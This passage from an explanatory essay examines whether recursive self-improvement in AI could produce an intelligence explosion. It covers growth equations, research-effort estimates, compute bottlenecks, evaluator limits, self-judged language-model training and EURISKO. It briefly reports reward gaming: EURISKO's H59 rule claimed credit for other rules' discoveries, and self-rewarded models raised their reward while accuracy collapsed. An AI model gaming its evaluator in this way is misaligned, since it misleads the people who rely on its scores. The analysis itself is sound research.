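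Growth economists describe this with an equation that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI software. Let A be the quality of the software, measured for example by how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

up to a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress becomes with more research effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly further progress gets harder as the software improves.

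Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A and

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). If λ is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time (2^−0.2 ≈ 0.87). In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling always takes 12 months.

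| λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 78 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

When λ is below β, progress keeps slowing but has no upper limit. In the first row, the software eventually becomes about ten times better each time the total time doubles. The main difference from Yudkowsky's compiler is that the compiler's total gain can never exceed 25 per cent.

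Feedback also speeds up progress below the threshold. If β were 1 and research effort stayed constant, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. With feedback and a λ of 0.7, it would take 1.23 times as long.

The doubling times in the last row shrink so fast that they add up to less than eight years, after which the equation makes the software infinitely good. The pattern must break before then, so λ above β can describe only a limited period of acceleration.

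### Estimates for software

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. They can estimate it from a period when software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew. The extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, so E^λ and A^β grew at the same rate. This means λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

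In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use this kind of evidence to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with a ratio between 1 and 4. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, published a more sceptical analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They measure research effort by counting published papers, and software quality by how much less computing a program needs to do equally well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these results with others and adds an estimate based mainly on the falling cost of running language models.

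| Software studied | Estimate by | Central λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, by papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, by running cost | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

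Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty, because the ratio depends heavily on what counts as progress. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, divided by the growth rate of staff at AI laboratories, 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. The 0.92 pools four estimates. The highest, 1.17, comes from the prices of running openly available models and would give a ratio of 1.36. The lowest, 0.09, would give a ratio of 0.10.

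The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on the amount of computing used in training. The rest came from changes that help more as models get larger. If laboratories could not have made most of these gains without more chips, past gains overstate what software research could achieve with a fixed number of them.

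Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for vision, language and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Tadepalli's model assumes that λ is at most 1 because people duplicate work. The estimate may be high because computing grew alongside the research workforce, so it includes some of the effect of the extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but list possible biases in the other direction, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training.

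Tadepalli also splits the single measure of quality into efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the other tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, which they do in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

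Most of these ratios describe a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three effects: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research. They measure capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. On their figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

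Over a recent gain of 16 points, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold speed-up, or about 9 per cent per point. Even if the fourfold figure is right, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect per point has been growing.

The growth rates behind all these figures are measurements, though often rough. The equation, the constancy of λ and β, and the rule that research effort rises in step with software quality are assumptions. Economists developed the equation for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for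 their experiments to finish.

### Whether scarce computing power caps the loop

Experiments also need chips. If automated researchers multiply while the supply of chips stays fixed, each has less computing for testing ideas. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, works out three cases:

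| How labour and computing combine | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Each can readily replace the other | λ > β |
| Each contributes a fixed share | (1 − computing's share) × λ > β |
| Neither can do much without the other | β < 0 |

The last condition would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a constant number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress, which is hard to reconcile with Bloom's findings.

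Ho and Whitfill apply the middle case. They estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at OpenAI, so they cut every estimate of λ/β to a third of its value. The highest falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and progress slows under every estimate. They also calculated λ/β from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, without counting papers. OpenAI's spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient. Weighting the two inputs by cost gives a ratio of about 0.96, or roughly 0.32 after the cut.

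Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing from how laboratories had divided their budgets as the relative price of the two changed. The elasticity is above 1 when the inputs can readily replace each other and near 0 when they cannot. One version of their model gave 2.58 and another gave −0.10. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way, since small ones sometimes predict large ones well.

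Some intermediate assumptions allow a large but limited speed-up. The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and computing replace each other only moderately well. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold (the maximum is 2⁵, or 32, if the two inputs have equal weight). This maximum limits how fast software improves but not how good it can become. But if β is 1, growth halves with every doubling of quality, so about five doublings would cancel the whole speed-up.

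A defender of the feedback loop can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if useful experiments stay the same size, but much less if laboratories use the freed compute to train larger models and then need larger experiments to learn about them. The defender can also point out that the ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. But this may be weak evidence if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, which have also grown enormously.

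Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on past progress will not settle the question. They propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

### Delay and a hardening frontier

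In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) adds to the feedback argument that an improvement takes time to reach the next system and that the field may be running out of improvements to find. He discounts the strength of the feedback for gains lost in testing, training and deployment, then divides it by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The result is a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When no gains are lost and both rates are constant, the number reduces to λ/β.

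The reproduction number does not depend on how fast research is going. More money or chips can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary growth. The delay also limits how fast improvements can amplify. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle. If a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research goes on in between.

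Burtsev then assumes that each research paradigm has a limit and that progress gets much harder near it. The reproduction number must therefore eventually fall below 1, so any self-amplification is temporary unless a new paradigm moves the limit. The fields in his examples all have the same limit. Without feedback, a field gets 80 per cent of the way there in 96 years. Weak feedback that never reaches the threshold shortens this to 74 years, and the strongest feedback he considers shortens it to about five years.

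The model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories brings 0.7 units of further improvement at that laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain its improvement alone, but together they have a feedback gain of 1.1. EURISKO was an isolated program, and its only such partner was Lenat.

Burtsev's thresholds follow from his equations, but his timelines depend on numbers he chose. He says that existing evidence does not separately identify the strength of the feedback, the share that survives, or the hardening of the frontier. The position of the limit is also uncertain. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over AI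 research. With that much room, a loop could accelerate for a long time before the limit mattered.

### A threshold of self-knowledge

Another proposal is that the threshold depends on a system's description of itself. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can produce offspring as complex as themselves, or more so. He argued that there must be a minimum complexity below which each generation is simpler than the last. A machine that reproduces itself needs a stored description of the whole machine and a working part that can both follow and copy that description.

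Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that lasting self-improvement has a similar requirement, which they call introspection. The system must be able to obtain a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving, simulate how that part works, and use the result to change it. They argue that if a system falls short of this, its changes may stay partial, depend on outside help or make the system worse.

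Part of the argument is mathematical. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates and modifies itself, and prove that any program capable of complete self-modification, as they define it, needs this two-part design. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

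The claim about today's language models rests on a review of experiments, not on these proofs. From that review, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models monitor themselves only partially and have incomplete access to their own workings. They call the link between introspection and lasting improvement a hypothesis, and they have no numerical scale on which to place the threshold.

A lack of self-access does not seem to be what stopped EURISKO. It met much of the requirement for self-access, yet its changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Its description of itself did not give it the knowledge to predict what a change would do. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues, who propose introspection only as a necessary condition.

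### Whether k stays the same

Yudkowsky called the linear arithmetic in his compiler example unrealistic, and there is good reason to expect k to change during a search. A compiler that tries its most promising optimisations first will gain less from extra time later. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can turn a real acceleration into a "growth spurt". Suppose a training run has two stages that each take 50 hours, and AI can improve only the second. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if the second stage becomes instantaneous, the run still takes 50 hours. AI would then have to improve the first stage for the acceleration to continue.

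The feedback gain can also rise if a new representation or a body of knowledge makes many later improvements possible, as Lenat hoped at different times. The gain can also differ between fields. EURISKO used lessons from one *Traveller* tournament to redesign its fleet for the next, but most of its new mathematical heuristics were of little use. A single value of k for the whole program would not show that difference.

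Yudkowsky's account is limited as an explanation of why EURISKO stalled, because if the program's improvements stopped leading to others, its feedback gain had fallen below 1 almost by definition. The account still has to explain why the gain fell, and the possible reasons include those other people had already given: an unsuitable language, too little knowledge and weak heuristics. Yudkowsky's own answer was a lack of insight, which is hard to separate from Lenat's diagnosis that the program knew too little. His account does add the threshold of 1, which explains why a program with complete access to its own rules can still stall, and why a modest increase in the quality of its changes could matter a great deal.

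### Hanson's question about what counts as recursive

Hanson asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's own design. Many inventions have given people new things to change, making further inventions possible. On this view, EURISKO's rewriting of its heuristics was one example of a process that occurs throughout the economy, where growth rates have very rarely changed.

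Yudkowsky gave the computer mouse as an example of an invention that was not recursive enough. Its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, hoped to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Yudkowsky supposed that a computer made people 10 per cent better at solving various problems. People still had to do most of the work, and a mouse could not design a better mouse, so k stayed below 1. The result might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted that modern office workers were only 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950, even at making computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain was the part people could reinvest in making still better tools, and that most office work contributed nothing to this.

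That reply concedes much of Hanson's point, because it makes the size of the reinvested gain matter more than where the change takes place. Sunehag proposes a similar test, under which self-improvement is recursive if each system contributes to building the next one, the next one needs less effort for an advance of about the same size, and this pattern continues over later generations. A new tool could pass this test while a rewritten mind could fail it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, similarly notes that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

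Yudkowsky could still argue that changes to a mind's own design tend to have a higher k, because they affect everything the mind does afterwards. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the size of an effect, and the problems with EURISKO's control code show that such changes can also be the hardest to get right. Faster progress would not prove the claim either. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up because more people and machines work on a problem, even while each advance takes more work than the one before.

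## The view that the search can go no further than its evaluator

The feedback argument assumes that a program can recognise an improvement. Yudkowsky's compiler can do this easily by timing the new version, but most searches have no such simple test. A search keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly. It therefore stops making progress when the evaluator can no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones, or when candidates can raise their scores without being any better, as H59 did in EURISKO by getting credit for other rules' discoveries. On this view, a better proposer only brings the search to the same stopping point sooner, and going further requires a better evaluator.

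### Gains on a bounded score

Part of this view follows from arithmetic. Suppose a score runs from 0 to 1, and a search starts at 0.4 and keeps only candidates that raise the score. Its gains can total at most 0.6, so it can make at most 60 gains of 0.01 or more, at most 600 of 0.001 or more, and so on for any size. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero, though not at every step, since a gain of 0.001 can come before a gain of 0.1.

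In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) state this view as a theorem about coding agents that repeatedly revise their own work. They checked the algebra in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. They call the theorem and its converse a stationarity dichotomy: gains shrink towards zero if quality has a fixed maximum, but quality eventually passes any maximum if every gain stays above some fixed amount.

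A search can also keep slowing down without ever reaching a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero. Their total grows slowly, reaching only about 14.4 after a million gains, but it eventually passes any number. Shrinking gains therefore do not show that a search has a ceiling, even though a ceiling guarantees them.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply the result to agents that keep the same language model but rewrite their harness, the code around the model that controls its search, tools and checks. They assume a given model has a maximum quality it can reach with any harness, so the agent's quality must eventually level off. But its gains need not shrink steadily before then, because a new harness may make new kinds of edit possible. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. In their data, coding agents gain less from each extra round of revision,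 and across 401 sessions, programmers who work with AI change less code with each successive commit. However, 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools show the same pattern, so the decline need not come from a limit in the model.

The proof also limits only the score, not the ability the score is supposed to measure. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a program gains 400 points with every useful step, and its evaluator is a series of games against one fixed opponent. The last column gives the number of games each version must play before the difference between them is twice its standard error, ignoring draws.

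| Lead over the fixed opponent | Expected score | Games needed to detect the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – |
| 400 | 0.909 | 8 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 56 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | about 550 |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | about 5,400 |

The program improves by the same amount each time, but its score seems to approach a ceiling, and each later step takes about ten times as many games to detect as the one before. With a budget of 1,000 games per version, the evaluator would probably miss the fourth step, and the search would stall even though the proposer was still producing large improvements. If each new version played the previous one instead, a few games would be enough to detect each improvement. EURISKO did something like this when it made its fleets fight one another.

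### Finding answers faster and accepting more of them

When a program's score rises, it may be finding acceptable answers faster, or it may have become able to produce answers it couldn't before. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates the two with a program that repairs small logic circuits. Each circuit has eight inputs and a tree of seven gates. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its inputs is true). All gates start as AND, and the program has to change them until the circuit gives the right output for every combination of inputs.

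If the program may change all seven gates, it can build 3⁷ = 2,187 different functions. When it tries them in a fixed order, it needs 1,094 checks on average. In another version, every failed check returns an input for which the circuit was wrong, and the program skips all later candidates that fail on that input. This version needs only about 10 checks, roughly a hundredth as many, but it can still produce only the same 2,187 functions.

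Now suppose the harness rejects any change except to the four gates next to the inputs. Only 81 functions remain, and no improvement to the search can add another. Lu's proof is easiest to follow with four inputs, where the target is true if the first two inputs are both true or the last two are both true. When only the first two are true, the gate for the last two receives two falses and outputs false, whether it is AND, OR or XOR. The top gate is still AND, so the circuit outputs false when it should output true.

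The limit in this example comes from a rule about permitted edits, not from poor judgement, but the same reasoning applies to any evaluator that rejects a whole class of good answers. Lu also proves that if an evaluator is right more often than not on each answer, repeating its check and taking the majority verdict makes it more reliable without changing which answers it ultimately accepts. This requires the errors to be independent across checks, which is hard to achieve when a language model judges the same answer several times.

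### Language models that judge their own answers

When a language model both proposes and evaluates answers, researchers can replace its judgements with the true answers to see what difference the evaluator makes. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using Google's Gemma 3 models and puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged them, and the researchers then trained it to prefer the ones it had judged correct. The following results are for a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

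| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 per cent |
| One self-judged round | 40.7 per cent |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3 per cent |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1 per cent |
| One round with true answers | 46.6 per cent |
| One self-judged round, then one with true answers | 53.2 per cent |

The self-judged rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The last two gains are at most slightly larger than the random variation in the results, and each figure comes from the best of several settings. Other settings left the model between 40.4 and 42.6 per cent after the third round, and the best setting could not have been identified without the true answers. The last row is the best evidence for the view. After one self-judged round, using the true answers added another 12.5 points, so the model could still learn much from a better evaluator.

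Self-judging worked much better in a larger model. The 12-billion-parameter version revised its answers in response to its own criticism and reached 52.8 per cent, against 53.6 per cent after one round with the true answers. This comparison overstates the success of self-judging, because a model can learn more from true answers in further rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 46.6 to 53.3 per cent after a second round with true answers, on harder puzzles. Still, the 12-billion-parameter result suggests that a model's evaluator can improve along with its proposer. The 1-billion-parameter model gained hardly anything from judging itself.

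Self-judging can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage in *Mind the Gap*. Their "generation-verification gap" is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after judging them, minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40 per cent of a model's answers are right and 64 per cent of those it keeps are right, the gap is 24 percentage points. Training the model to give answers like the ones it kept can raise its accuracy by about that much.

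In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on school mathematics problems, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. On trivia questions there was hardly any gap at the start, since someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Only the largest models checked small sudoku puzzles well enough to benefit, even though these puzzles are easy to check by following the rules.

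Although a judge that is right more often than not could go on removing errors, the gap closes quickly, probably because of which errors the judge misses. Suppose a judge keeps 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and after each round the model gives answers in exactly the proportions the judge kept. The middle column below shows what happens if the judge's mistakes are random. The last column shows what happens if the judge has a blind spot, so that it keeps one kind of wrong answer as often as it keeps right answers and rejects every other kind.

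| After round | Accuracy with random mistakes | Accuracy with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1 | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 2 | 83 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 3 | 93 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 4 | 97 per cent | 64 per cent |

The first round looks the same in both cases. After that, the judge with a blind spot has removed every error it can detect, and the gap is zero. A model that judges its own answers is likely to have blind spots, because a misconception that leads it to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. Using several models helps only if they have different misconceptions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 coding agents, all based on models from one company, and most of the agents failed the same 23 of 55 tasks.

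Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the closing gap with a pair of equations. Write G for the judge's lead over the solver. The solver improves at a rate proportional to αG, and the judge at a slower rate proportional to βG, so the lead shrinks exponentially. If we leave out a constant that allows some of the lead to remain unused, a starting lead of G₀ gives the solver a total gain of

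G₀ / (1 − β/α).

This is the formula for Yudkowsky's compiler, with β/α in place of the feedback gain k. If the judge improves half as fast as the solver, a lead of 10 points produces a total gain of 20. If the judge improves just as fast as the solver, the gain has no limit. In this model, the limit depends on both how good the judge is at the start and how much it improves during the search.

Sun and colleagues' equations fit their measurements well over ten passes of training, but ten passes are too few to distinguish a ceiling from an endless slowdown. They also fitted the model's confidence in its answers rather than its accuracy. When they added answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, one small model's final accuracy rose from 49.2 to 52.5 per cent on hard mathematics problems. It fell slightly on easier ones, where DeepSeek-V3 had little advantage as a judge.

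### When the model learns to fool itself

Training a model for longer on answers it judges itself can make it worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a model for giving the most common of its own answers to each mathematics problem. At first it improved as fast as a model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence and tuned each method separately. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

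The reason is that each training step makes the model's most common answer more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Training will push it towards always giving that wrong answer. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 3 of 25 cases. In the others, it only became more confident. Greater confidence can still help on other problems, and training on problems the model got wrong sometimes corrected its answers to different ones.

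Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had already seen this kind of collapse with the same majority reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). On a large set of competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. The reward measured only whether the model's answers agreed, and they agreed perfectly.

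Self-judging can still produce substantial gains before this happens. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, gained 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 6.7 on another contest after training on answers it had checked itself. The best results came from writing eight answers to each question and checking them strictly. With fewer answers, strict checking left too little to train on. The gains are measured against the starting model, so they do not show how many more rounds would have helped.

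### Exact evaluators and the proofs of 2026

A model that judges its own work has to detect its own errors, which become harder to find as the obvious ones disappear. He and colleagues point out that a proof checker or a compiler avoids this problem because it stays just as reliable as the model's work becomes more sophisticated. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 self-improving systems, 69 per cent of which work towards a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

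In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests, trained judges and a model's own confidence. They find that the strongest self-improvement tends to occur with the most reliable evaluators, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. EURISKO fits the pattern, since its best results were in fleet and chip design, where it had a simulator. But those subjects were also newer than mathematics, with more left to discover.

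In October and November 2026, OpenAI released two AI-generated proofs that show how much a program can discover when an exact check is available. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

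The other proof concerns how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. Andreas Maier explains it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, though many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

These results count against any version of the view that requires an evaluator to understand a subject as well as the proposer does. Lean can check each step of a proof without information about why the step is there or whether the idea behind it is new. An evaluator can therefore be far simpler than the discoveries it accepts, as long as the question has a precise answer.

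However, people had chosen both questions long before. Lean certifies that a theorem is true, and it would accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A program that earned a point for every new theorem could go on to prove 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 4 = 8 and so on. Its hit rate would be 100 per cent by that measure, even though it had stopped producing anything useful on the first day. Lean also cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. It rejects nearly finished proofs and hopeless ones alike, so the proposer needs some other guide until it succeeds.

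An exact evaluator does not guarantee steady training either. Chen and colleagues describe a model that was trained to write code and rewarded only when the code passed a genuine check. The share of problems it solved rose and then collapsed, in some runs almost to zero. The evaluator had not been accepting incorrect code, so the problem was in the training process.

### Searching for the evaluator itself

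To decide which concepts were worth pursuing, AM used rules that Lenat had written. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. Their environment, FERMAT, builds new definitions and conjectures from old ones and tries to prove the conjectures. EvoAbstract uses a language model to write short Python functions that rate how interesting each concept is. It uses each function to guide FERMAT's choices in timed runs, then has the language model modify the functions that did best.

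A function earned a point for every item on a fixed list that it helped FERMAT find. For number theory, the list had 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. For a finite field with 27 elements, which is a small number system, it had 67 items. Every eight rounds, EvoAbstract picked out useful pieces of code and stored them in a library for later functions. The researchers compared EvoAbstract with FunSearch, which here was the same method without the library, and with handwritten measures from HR, a discovery program from 2000. The table shows the average number of listed items found per run.

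| Guide | Starting from zero and "add one" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best handwritten measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The best handwritten measure favoured concepts that took few steps to build. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved measures found nearly three times as many items as it did, so a program can improve on people's rules for what is interesting. The library of stored code made much less difference. EvoAbstract's small lead in arithmetic is well within the variation between its four runs, and in the other two settings it improved quickly, then levelled off while FunSearch kept improving. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this "lock-in" because the language model kept building on the stored code and stopped producing varied functions.

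FERMAT did not get very far into number theory with the evolved measures. Even with the best of them, it found only about 24 of the 180 items, and some measures rated equality so highly that FERMAT produced many redundant statements about it. When it started from arithmetic, FERMAT discovered prime numbers, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it seldom did anything valuable with primes. AM, by contrast, had gone on to unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture.

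The search for an evaluator also needed its own evaluator, the textbook list. This list could reward a measure for leading to mathematics that people already valued, but not for leading to a worthwhile concept nobody had thought of. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) similarly aims to work out what mathematicians find interesting so that discovery systems can select results on that basis. This could make such systems much more useful, but their standards would still come from people.

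### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang think that this dependence on existing standards is a deeper obstacle than the vocabulary gap. A system that invents concepts must also decide which to keep, a difficulty they call the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard is clear but the result is slow to arrive, as when a drug needs years of trials. In the harder case, nobody can state the tasks that would prove a concept's worth until the concept exists. Physicists could not have used questions about entropy to judge whether the concept was worth keeping, because nobody could ask those questions without it.

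The earlier example of naming a pair of words shows how a sensible evaluator can make this mistake. The name gives a net saving only from the third use. If the present tasks would use it twice, an evaluator based only on those tasks will reject it, even if a hundred later tasks would use it. Someone who knew about the later tasks could correct the evaluator, but the problem is harder when nobody can list them.

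In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a related failure they call frame lock-in. A system can have a reliable evaluator, avoid collapse and keep producing varied candidates, yet pursue a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Its own scores will not show this, because they measure progress towards that goal. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem from evaluating it well, so even a perfect proof checker would not solve the first problem.

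One reply is that people cannot foresee how a concept will be used either. Mathematicians use rough guides, such as simplicity and unexpected connections between fields, and a program could use the same ones. Cao and Yang partly accept this reply, saying that people deal with the problem in science by letting many researchers follow their curiosity. But a rough guide is still an evaluator, and a program that searches hard enough for simple or surprising concepts may find ones that satisfy the guide but are useless.

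A fixed evaluator can also reward a new concept indirectly. EURISKO's simulator reported only the outcomes of battles and could not evaluate design principles. The program still found the rule that the best choice is usually nearly extreme, because fleets that followed it won. The rule also proved useful after the organisers changed the game. Indirect reward works when a concept improves results soon enough for the program to detect the benefit, but Cao and Yang are concerned with concepts that do not. They offer historical examples but no experiment, so it is unclear how often a program discards a concept it would later have needed.

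As a remedy, they suggest a population of searchers that keeps some apparently useless concepts until a use appears. A researcher could test this by running the same proposer with and without this reserve and comparing the hit rates late in the search. The reserve would have to be selective, because a program that keeps every combination of its concepts soon has billions to consider.

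## The view that better proposals and archives can keep the search going

EURISKO changed its rules with little ability to predict the effects, and AM always worked on the task with the highest priority. Perhaps the programs stalled because these components were weak, in which case the stalls are little evidence about self-improving search in general. A better program would then propose changes using knowledge of what it is changing, keep some inferior candidates because they may lead somewhere, and improve the procedure that makes the improvements. Researchers have now built programs with each of these features and, in several cases, measured how the programs perform without them.

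### Language models as mutation operators

Evolutionary search needs a mutation operator, a component that turns an existing candidate into a slightly different one. EURISKO's operators swapped an AND for an OR, or one Lisp function for another, and most of the results were useless. A language model takes the whole candidate as input and has been trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are much more likely to run and do something sensible. That training supplies some of the knowledge Lenat hoped to get from Cyc. A separate evaluator still scores each new program.

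FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, made this method well known. One of its problems was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch searched for a short function that gives each of the 3⁸ = 6,561 points a priority, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not form a line with two already chosen, and the evaluator counted the chosen points. FunSearch repeatedly showed the language model some of the better functions found so far, asked for a new one, and scored and stored the result. It found a set of 512 points, when the largest previously known set had 496.

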